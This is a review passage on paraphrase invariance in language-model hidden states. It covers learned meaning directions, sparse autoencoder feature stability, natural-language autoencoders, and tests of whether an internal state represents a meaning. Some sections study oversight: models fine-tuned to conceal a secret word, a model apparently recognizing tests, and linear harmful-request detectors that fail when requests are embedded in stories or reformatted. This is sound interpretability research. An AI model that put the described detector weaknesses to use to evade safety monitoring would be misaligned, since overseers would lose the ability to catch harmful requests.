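Ahtesham and Zhong treat meaning near an anchor as a local quotient. They count two movements of the hidden state away from the anchor as equivalent if they differ only by a movement that rewording could produce. But they learn a single set of 256 directions, which they call atoms, for all anchors. Training rewards the atoms for reconstructing changes of meaning, using at most 32 atoms for each change, and penalizes them for responding to paraphrases.

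The table shows the average ratio of the squared movement caused by changing the meaning to the squared movement caused by rewording. The last column comes from a separate experiment that left 284 of the 1,400 groups out of training entirely.

| Model | Random directions | PCA | Learned directions, new sentences in familiar groups | Learned directions, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
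| Llama | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| Gemma | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| GLM | 0.86 | 0.93 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Falcon | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 1.56 |

The learned directions are clearly more sensitive to meaning than to wording, and most of this advantage carries over to new groups, so some directions must be useful for many different sentences. But with a true linear quotient, rewording would cause no movement and the ratio would be infinite. Even in GLM, rewording causes roughly half as much squared movement as a change of meaning.

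The directions also work for styles of paraphrase that weren't in the training data. The paraphrases come in eight styles, and Ahtesham and Zhong repeated the training with two styles left out at a time. The ratio for the left-out styles stayed above 1 in every model. It was higher than the ratio for the trained styles when questions and passives were left out, but 60 to 69 percent of that ratio when simplified and verbose versions were left out.

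The source of the paraphrases mattered more. The ratio rose when directions learned from a Mistral model's paraphrases were tested on a Qwen model's. In the reverse test, it fell to between 31 and 71 percent of its original value but stayed above 1. The ratio therefore partly reflects how much a particular model changes sentences when it paraphrases them.

Ahtesham and Zhong also made the directions more local by letting the anchor determine how strongly each one counts. Compared with the fixed version, this raised the ratio for familiar groups but lowered it for new groups in all seven models. When they let the directions themselves turn from one anchor to another, the ratio rose as high as 40, but the directions no longer reconstructed changes of meaning. The training method may have caused this failure, so real models might still use different directions for different subjects.

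Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, looked for shared directions in a simpler way. They describe their method with a cellular sheaf, a mathematical structure that assigns a vector space to every point and every link of a network. The points are sentences, and the links join paraphrases. For each link, they use a linear map to reduce the two sentences' hidden states to 128 coordinates, then take the difference, Δ. The average of (w·Δ)² over all links measures how much paraphrases differ along a direction w. They prove that, for a single layer, this method amounts to finding the directions in which the paraphrase differences have the least variance.

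Grant and Wang kept the 20 directions with the least disagreement and used them to retrieve facts from new wordings. Across eight models, this beat a standard method called LEACE by an average of 17.1 percentage points, although LEACE kept all the coordinates. In GPT-2, their method scored 85.3 percent and LEACE scored 43.1 percent. LEACE is a weak baseline because it is designed to erase a chosen property from hidden states, not to find what paraphrases share. Most of the gain remained when Grant and Wang replaced the fitted map to 128 coordinates with a random one.

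In a comparison more relevant to equivalence classes, they found that linking all the paraphrases of a fact to one another, instead of treating them as separate pairs, improved retrieval by a further 6.5 points. The differences between two wordings of a fact therefore don't fully show how its other wordings can vary.

Low disagreement alone isn't evidence of meaning, since paraphrases also agree on any coordinate that is the same for every sentence. The retrieval scores are the evidence that the 20 directions carry meaning.

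### Which changes of meaning stand out

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. The table gives Ahtesham and Zhong's ratio for the learned directions in two models.

| What changes | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The thing under discussion | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| An attribute | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A relation | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Whether the statement is negated | 3.80 | 1.69 |
| A quantity | 1.52 | 0.91 |
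| The time | 2.32 | 1.46 |
| What the speaker wants | 1.57 | 0.84 |

Negating a sentence clearly moves the hidden state along these directions, but replacing one thing with another usually moves it less than rewording does. A question about dolphin conservation and one about whale conservation differ in meaning, yet they could easily end up closer together than two wordings of the dolphin question. A quotient that merged such questions would group sentences by topic or type of statement rather than by meaning.

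*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares 16 models and finds a similar pattern with a different method. It ranks the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model, then computes the correlation between two models' rankings to measure whether the same sentences are close together in both. To test a change of meaning, it compares the distances between original sentences in one model with the distances from original sentences to altered ones in the other.

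Negating sentences, such as changing "A person is riding the bicycle" to "Nobody is riding the bicycle", lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping the roles in sentences such as "The president advised the doctor", or reversing the order of two sentences in a story, barely changed it. Each model might still represent the two versions differently, because this method only measures their distances from other sentences. But the broad arrangement that models share seems to depend much more on which words a sentence contains than on who did what to whom.

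Negation also adds or removes a distinctive word such as "nobody", which could explain part of its effect in both studies. The second study gives some evidence that this doesn't explain all of it, because the effect was smallest in the first layer, where differences between words should be most visible, and grew through the middle of the network.

### Changing the hidden state and watching the output

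A model might arrange its hidden states by meaning without using that arrangement. To test whether the model uses it, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced part of the anchor's hidden state with the corresponding part from another sentence, then ran the later layers on the result. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the swap. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

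| Source of the new part | Swap inside the meaning subspace | Swap outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Related sentence with another meaning | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.986 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

The middle column shows what we would expect if the subspace held the meaning. The other eight models gave similar results, with 0.03 to 0.05 for paraphrases, 0.34 to 0.43 for related sentences and 0.97 to 0.99 for unrelated ones. Swaps inside the subspace also had larger effects than swaps outside it on 200 short reasoning problems, such as working out which country someone lives in from their town.

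But a paraphrase swap also moves the hidden state less, because the method selects directions along which paraphrases hardly differ. Suppose the relevant coordinate is 5.0 for the anchor, 5.1 for a paraphrase and 9.0 for a sentence with another meaning. Swapping in the paraphrase's value changes the coordinate by 0.1, and swapping in the other sentence's value changes it by 4.0. The larger change would probably affect the output more, whatever the coordinate represents. A fair comparison needs swaps of equal size, or random changes of the same length as each swap, but Dasgupta and colleagues report neither.

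The last column shows a further problem. For paraphrases, swapping the part outside the subspace changed the output more than three times as much as swapping the part inside it. If the outside part contained only irrelevant wording, swapping it should have had little effect. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that it probably contains some meaning too. Oddly, swapping in the outside part of an unrelated sentence, which presumably differs more in wording, had a smaller effect than swapping in that of a paraphrase.

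Effect sizes vary widely within the paper too. At layer 3 of Mistral 7B, swapping in a changed meaning has an effect of 0.002 in one set of results, while swaps inside the subspace have an average effect of 0.183 in another. The contrast between paraphrases and other sentences is therefore more trustworthy than any single effect size.

Ahtesham and Zhong's experiment includes the missing controls. They took a sentence with a changed meaning, subtracted its active atoms from its hidden state, and checked whether the model's predictions moved toward those for the anchor. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means a complete match, the median was between 0.07 and 0.29, depending on the model. Adding the atoms to the anchor's hidden state had a similar effect in the other direction. Changes of the same length along inactive atoms had almost no effect, and the same was true of changes along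 the active atoms with their weights shuffled.

This rules out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. It doesn't show that the effect depends on these particular atoms. Together they approximate the difference between the two hidden states, so subtracting them makes one state more like the other, and a good approximation built from other directions should work too. PCA reconstructs these differences almost as accurately, but the researchers don't report trying the same intervention with it. The modest scores also show that most of the difference in the model's predictions remains after the swap.

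Grant and Wang tested the coordinates of the hidden state that vary most between paraphrases. Removing them changed the output of nine models 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing other coordinates with the same overall variability. When they also tested removing the directions in which paraphrases differ most, the models' recall of facts fell to between 0 and 5 percent. Removing random directions left recall unchanged in the models with 7 billion parameters.

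Directions that look like nuisance directions to a researcher are useful to the model because predicting the next token requires the exact wording. The loss of factual recall suggests that the same directions also carry information about content. This loss would not occur if meaning and wording were in completely separate subspaces.

### Differences among paraphrases are not noise

If models represented each meaning as a class of sentences, with random scatter inside each class, the scatter in two separately trained models should be unrelated. Suppose one model puts three paraphrases at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another. If these distances were random, another model would be as likely to rank them in the reverse order as in the same order.

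*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* tests this with its 150 groups of 50 paraphrases. Within a group, the average correlation between two models' distances between sentences was 0.50. It was 0.48 among the anchor sentences, which have different meanings, so models agree about as well on how paraphrases differ as on how unrelated sentences differ. Among sentences that shared a grammatical form but not a meaning, the correlation was 0.33.

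The differences within a group of paraphrases are clearly systematic. They probably reflect features like length, style and shared vocabulary, which any language model needs to track. The correlation between models was 0.31 even for lists of made-up words, so meaning can't explain all of the agreement. The models could still have classes, with clearly separated groups whose members are arranged in similar ways across models, because the correlation within a group doesn't measure its distance from other groups.

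The agreement is much weaker among close neighbors in ordinary web text. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when each sentence was compared with just its nearest 0.5 percent. Part of this drop is expected, because a correlation tends to shrink when the values cover a narrow range. Still, grouping sentences by their nearest neighbors may produce quite different groups in different models. The contrast with the paraphrase groups also suggests that a sentence's paraphrases spread well beyond its nearest neighbors.

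The sample included eight older encoders such as BERT. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, and much larger models could arrange paraphrases differently. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked ten examples of each kind by hand.

### Translations as paraphrases

A translation is a paraphrase that often shares few or no words with the original, so shared vocabulary is less likely to explain any similarity between their hidden states. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 translate single words between languages, for example from French to Chinese. They applied the model's final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which word was most probable at each layer. In the middle layers, it was often the English word, although the task didn't involve English. The Chinese word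 overtook it only in the last layers.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states in the middle layers. To some extent, so do code and arithmetic and their English descriptions. Changing these hidden states using one type of input had predictable effects on the output for another, so the later layers seem to use this similarity.

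Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this more directly with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one text with a hidden state from another. They could change either the word the model was translating or the output language without changing the other. When they averaged the hidden states for the same concept across several languages and put the average into the model, its translations got slightly better.

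One would expect this if each hidden state were the sum of a shared concept vector and a language-specific vector. Say the concept vector is (4, 0), French adds (0, 1), and German adds (0, −1). Averaging the French and German states gives (4, 0), which keeps the concept and removes the difference between the languages. Language would then behave much like a nuisance direction for the concept, although the model still needs it to produce the right output.

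Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this kind of sharing in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, plus separate features for the output language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model answered with a synonym in each language. They also compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the active features overlapped most in the middle of the model, and more than they did in a smaller model.

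These results are the best evidence that models represent something that differently worded texts have in common. But the interventions mostly involved single words or simple concepts, and a model could have a shared representation of "small" without having one for a whole sentence. The features also overlapped only partly, and English had a special role in several of the experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues did not test multilingual text, and the 16-model comparison used only English, so neither study shows whether translation moves a hidden state in the same directions as rewording.

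### Which layers group paraphrases

The first layers mostly reflect which words a text contains. In the 16-model comparison, one model received the original sentences and the other received either paraphrases or the original words in random order. In the first layer, the scrambled sentences matched the originals better than the paraphrases did, but the paraphrases overtook them within the early layers. Near the end of the network, the correlation was 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences, compared with 0.47 when both models received the originals.

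The other studies also point to the middle layers, though the exact depth varies. In Falcon, Ahtesham and Zhong's ratio rose from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12, then fell to 1.05 at layer 28. In Llama, it was 1.83 at layer 4 and stayed above 1 through the final layer. Gemma's ratio was 14 at layer 4, but the researchers discount this because paraphrases hardly moved the hidden state along the learned directions there, which made the denominator tiny.

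Dasgupta and colleagues report the clearest separation in the middle to late layers. They illustrate this with a single group in one Llama model, where the largest values of λ rose with depth. Hidden states also get longer with depth, which can raise λ because the constant added to P stays the same. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore select layers by each value's share of the layer's total rather than by its raw size.

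A decline near the output makes sense because the last layers have to turn what the model has computed into a particular next token in a particular language, so wording matters again. The translation experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the output language becomes dominant in the late layers.

Even if several layers group paraphrases, they may not do it in the same way. Grant and Wang tested this by fitting a rotation from one layer's hidden states to another's and measuring the share of variation in paraphrase comparisons that the rotation could not account for. The share was 0.0001 for Mistral 7B and 0.079 for Llama 2 7B, while random numbers would give 0.25. So a direction that doesn't vary with wording at one layer may carry over almost unchanged in one model but not in another. They used only 30 pairs of paraphrases and eight coordinates per layer, so the exact values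 could easily change with more data.

### How complete the grouping is

Ahtesham and Zhong tested whether paraphrases fall into recognizable groups. For each new paraphrase, they searched all 1,400 anchors for the one whose hidden state had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's. Random guessing would find the right anchor 0.07 percent of the time. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

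| Model | Whole hidden state | 256 PCA directions | 256 learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 44.0% | 29.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama | 41.9% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Gemma | 38.4% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen | 28.7% | 20.4% | 29.1% |
| GLM | 41.1% | 28.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek | 40.7% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Falcon | 40.3% | 25.8% | 31.4% |

These scores are far above chance, so the hidden states contain a lot of information about which sentences belong together. But in every model, more than half of the paraphrases were closest to the wrong anchor. Some of these errors are probably confusions between questions on the same topic, because the anchors cover only 274 topics.

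Accuracy varied widely with the style of the paraphrase. With the whole hidden state, Mistral matched 70 percent of formal paraphrases to the right anchor but only 29 percent of verbose ones, and Qwen matched 58 percent of formal paraphrases but only 11 percent of passive ones. The learned directions raised Qwen's score for passive paraphrases to 19 percent but lowered its score for formal ones to 51 percent.

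The learned directions did slightly better than the whole hidden state in two models and worse in the other five, so they don't give a linear quotient by meaning, which would bring nearly every paraphrase to its own anchor. They compress the useful information into 256 numbers much better than PCA does, but they don't turn loose groups of paraphrases into equivalence classes.

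## What this means for reading meanings from a model

Semantic interpretability is the attempt to state in human terms what an internal state of a model represents. For example, a researcher might notice that one coordinate of a hidden state is high after some sentences and low after others, and conclude that it represents a theater being half full. Developers want such readings so they can tell, for instance, whether a model has recognized a request as harmful.

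Such a statement is incomplete until it names an equivalence relation. It implies that the coordinate has the same value after all sentences with the same meaning, so it predicts nothing definite until we know which sentences those are. Take "The theater was half full" and "The theater was half empty":

| Relation | Equivalent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same truth conditions | yes | neither can be true without the other |
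| Same continuations | no | "to the producers' relief" is likelier after the first |
| Same answer to "What share of the seats was taken?" | yes | the answer is half |
| Same human label for tone | no | the first sounds more hopeful |

If the coordinate has the same value after both sentences, it could represent attendance but not tone. If the values differ, it could represent tone but not attendance alone. A researcher who hasn't chosen an equivalence relation in advance can count either result as a success.

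### A test in three parts

Suppose someone has named the relation and claims that some part of the hidden state, such as a coordinate or a direction, represents a meaning. We can test the claim in three ways:

1. The feature should stay the same when we reword the text without changing its meaning.
2. It should change when the meaning changes.
3. If we replace its value with the value from a text with another meaning, the model's behavior should change to fit that other meaning.

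A coordinate that always equals 1 passes the first part but not the second. A coordinate that later layers ignore can pass the first two parts but not the third.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as its standard for the third part. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The features came from a substitute model trained to imitate Haiku, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself. The swap alone doesn't show that the Texas feature would also appear if the question were worded differently.

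A probe's success isn't enough by itself to pass any part of the test. Suppose we train a linear probe to distinguish sentences saying that something closed, all containing "closed", from sentences saying that something opened, all containing "opened". It could classify new sentences of both kinds perfectly and still misclassify "The bridge shut", because it may have learned only to detect a word. It could also give the same answer for "The bridge never closed" as for "The bridge closed". And the model might not use the direction the probe found, since a hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. Semantic entropy probes, similarly, can predict how much a model's answers vary without showing that the model represents the meanings of those answers.

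Guerner and colleagues object that a probe adds a classifier that isn't part of the model, so they measure information with the model's own word probabilities instead. They also want a concept's subspace to be removable without losing other information, which high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee.

### Sparse autoencoders under rewording

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few items in a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, has its own vector, and there are usually far more features than coordinates in the hidden state. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, 4) can be built from the first two vectors, with weights of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a weight of 5.

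In the TopK version, the autoencoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets any negative ones to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's vector and sums the results and a constant vector. Training brings the sum closer to the original hidden state. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in this process requires the features to mean anything to people. Researchers name a feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it most.

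This way of naming features can hide a feature's failure to activate on other relevant texts. A feature might look like a detector of harmful requests because all its strongest examples are harmful requests, yet stay inactive on many others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature.

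Of 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Human judges couldn't distinguish 79 percent of the missed texts from the original examples, compared with 83 percent for real examples. However, the new texts weren't paraphrases, and two sentences about different watermelons can both fit a watermelon feature without having the same meaning.

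Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the probability that a feature active on a sentence stays active on its paraphrase, averaging the hidden states over all the tokens in each text. In GPT-2, features active at least half of the time stayed active on 96 to nearly 100 percent of paraphrases. This is weak evidence that they track meaning, because a feature that is active on almost every text will usually stay active on an unrelated sentence too.

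Rare features, which they defined as those active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, are a better test. The table shows how often these features survived before and after a repair that Huang and colleagues designed.

| Model | Smaller autoencoder | Larger autoencoder | Larger, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.0% | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 98.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |

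In GPT-2, the main cause of the decline was k, the number of features allowed to be active. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered survival by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the size of the dictionary changed it by less than 2 points. Many rare features rank only just above the cutoff for being active. Those closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it. One feature ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th after a paraphrase.

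A feature can therefore disappear even though the hidden state has barely changed. This makes the feature unreliable for reading meaning, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the meaning. Some rare features may represent particular words or grammar, in which case they should disappear when the wording changes.

The repair trains features to stay ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On new GPT-2 sentences, it raised survival from 46.7 to 55.5 percent. But it also made features more likely to stay active when Huang and colleagues substituted a paraphrase of a different sentence. The gap in survival between correct and mismatched paraphrases rose only from 23.8 to 24.8 points, so the repair improved results on the first part of the test much more than on the second.

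Changes of meaning can also affect too many features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the features that had been active on the noun. One would expect "yellow shovel", for example, to keep the features for a shovel and add some for yellow. A TopK autoencoder limits how many features can be active, so new features can push out old ones, but they also saw features switch off in autoencoders without a fixed limit. They warn that the result may not carry over to paraphrases.

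Features also differ between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that do not reappear often respond to spelling, capitals or punctuation, while those that do reappear respond more often to how words function in context. So checking which features reappear across several autoencoders may help find ones worth testing on paraphrases.

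Some researchers already use these features to measure sameness of meaning. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) define a semantic persistence score, the average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of matching passages in two texts. They use it when rewriting training texts, choosing from three candidate paraphrases the one with the highest score after subtracting a measure of shared wording.

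This use of the score assumes that features stay stable when a sentence is reworded, so a high score for the chosen paraphrases is not evidence for that assumption. Two sentences can also have a high score without having the same meaning. Suppose four features represent a closure, a formal wording, a casual wording and a negation. If the original sentence has the values (2, 1, 0, 0) and a casual paraphrase has (2, 0, 1, 0), their score is 0.80. A negated sentence with the values (2, 1, 0, 0.5) scores 0.98 against the original.

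Ertan and colleagues define two texts as equivalent if their score reaches a threshold and replacing one with the other in the training data hardly changes the trained model's usefulness. But like other relations based on closeness, this one isn't transitive, so it doesn't define equivalence classes.

The paper's main finding is that methods for detecting whether a model trained on a given text became much less accurate when the model had trained on paraphrases of it. The methods mostly detect exact wording, but a copyright dispute may also concern paraphrases, so the choice of equivalence relation matters in court.

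### Turning hidden states into text

Other methods describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a description of a hidden state, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance between the original and rebuilt states is small. The versions for three Claude models had 60 to 80 percent less error than always guessing the average state.

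The description is one of a class of interchangeable texts. Paraphrasing it, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But these changes were to the description, not the prompt, so they don't test whether two paraphrases of the same prompt lead to equivalent descriptions.

The class of interchangeable descriptions can also be too broad. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims in the descriptions from a published verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B with false alternatives. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims clearly affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the method often misses information that the hidden state does contain. But removing all the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor seems to depend much more on the gist than on the details.

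*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for part of the problem. A description fits a set of possible hidden states, but the usual training signal depends only on the average of that set. Suppose the state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). The best guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

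Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for helping to remove noise from the hidden state. If noise moves (1, 0) to a point between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" shows that the original was (1, 0). In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

To measure usefulness, Lek and colleagues have a separate model answer questions from the description alone. They compare the result with the one it gets from the description of a similar text that has a different answer. For "Who lent the book?", they might compare "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan scores zero. Scores rose early in training, so the descriptions convey more than the topic. Yet in four published verbalizers, more than 75 percent of the claims were unsupported by the source text or contradicted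 it.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three were given exactly the same text, but the verbalizer's descriptions of them differed. Across twelve such models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. The common objection that a verbalizer might merely guess the text the model has read and repeat it can't explain this result. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most of their test models by describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's hidden state and the original model's.

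In the most recent evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use tasks with known answers. In one, Qwen3 8B had to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better reading the verbalizer's descriptions than reading the text itself. The hidden states evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

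All the scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and methods for solving math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Most scores improved when the verbalizer was given several layers and earlier positions, and training ended with a short stage that rewarded true claims. But when true claims were rewarded throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

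These changes didn't help with the task of judging whether a misleading hint caused the model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite earlier work in which verbalizers and similar tools didn't improve predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. So describing the current state can't replace the second part of the test, where we change the meaning and see what happens.

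Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes of this kind when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes tests, rewriting exam questions as ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The two versions have the same answer but differ in how much they look like a test, so a feature for the answer should stay the same while one for "this is a test" should change. Across eleven sets of prompts, descriptions of the more realistic versions mentioned testing less often than descriptions of the originals, or equally often, though several of the differences were within the noise.

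They also tried the third part of the test when Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme and rebuilt a hidden state from both the original and the edited description. They then added the scaled difference between the two states to the model's own hidden state. The model switched to the new rhyme about half of the time, though its sentences were sometimes odd.

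Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that they show the description is right about what the state does. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would if the prompt had mentioned a mouse. They also argue that good reconstruction only shows that a description identifies a state, just as you can identify a book by its shelf number without knowing what it is about.

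Some readers answer specific questions about a hidden state instead of describing it freely. Their answers can depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained readers of this kind, simple rewordings of the question shifted the readers' scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

### Directions or local coordinates

Some researchers think single directions or linear subspaces are good enough for practical use. Guerner and colleagues favor them partly because simple algorithms can find them and erase a concept from a hidden state. Ahtesham and Zhong argue that rewording a text moves its hidden state in directions that depend on the text, so meaning needs local coordinates. As a compromise, their method uses the same directions everywhere but weights them differently around each text.

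The two views make different predictions about a detector trained on one wording and used on another. For example, suppose we train a detector of harmful requests on plain wording and use it on requests hidden inside a story. The table shows imaginary hidden states under each view.

| Request | Plain wording | In a story, shared direction | In a story, local coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
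| Harmless | (−2, 0) | (−2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Plainly worded training examples don't determine how the detector should use the second coordinate. It might subtract the second coordinate from the first and classify the text as harmful if the result is positive. This rule works on plain requests, but it gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the harmful story, so it misses the story even if harm has a shared direction. Failure on a new wording is therefore compatible with both views.

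Retraining the detector on both wordings is a better way to distinguish a shared direction from local coordinates. With a shared direction, the detector can learn to use only the first coordinate, which also works for other wordings. With the local coordinates in the last column, no linear detector can classify all four requests correctly, because the midpoint between the two harmful requests is the same as the midpoint between the two harmless ones. The detector would first have to recognize the wording and then apply a different rule to each.

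In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained linear safety detectors on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using unaltered prompts. They then applied the same detectors, without retraining, to prompts with irrelevant context, a new format or small edits. These changes are milder than full paraphrases.

A linear detector's margin, its distance from the wrong decision, changes by the sum of each feature's weight times that feature's change. If the margin is 0.6 and three features contribute −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the new margin is −0.1 and the detector makes a mistake. A feature that doesn't change has no effect on the margin, even if its weight is large. In 27 autoencoders for eight models, new context and formats caused larger recurring changes than small edits did.

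Many of these changes were predictable. The features that moved consistently in some versions of a prompt moved the same way in about 87 percent of new versions. Mei and Ma used these features and the original margin to predict which prompts would cause repeated errors. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.935 for Gemma and 0.958 for Llama, compared with 0.863 and 0.901 for the margin alone. This fits the view that rewording moves hidden states along recurring directions that a better linear detector could learn to ignore.

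But the directions weren't the same for every kind of change. For Gemma, 20 features chosen for one kind of change accounted for 43 percent of that change's effect on the detector, while features chosen for a different kind accounted for 33 percent. For Llama, the figures were 56 and 44 percent. Mei and Ma also chose the features separately for each prompt, so a fixed set might do worse. They didn't retrain the detectors on several wordings and test them on another, which would compare the two views more directly.

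In the paraphrase experiments by Ahtesham and Zhong, local weights made the directions less useful for new groups of sentences. For now, a developer has more reason to train a linear detector on many styles of wording than to build a local one. The developer should then test the linear detector on styles missing from its training data.

Developers could also train the model to keep chosen content readable by a linear probe, as Dingeto did with an added training objective. In Pythia 160M, a small model, the objective raised the AUROC of new probes for 64 chosen words from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99 and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. However, these probes detected particular words, so a probe for "closed" needn't respond to "shut". To make meanings readable this way, developers would have to give paraphrases the same label during training, which again means deciding which sentences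 count as equivalent.
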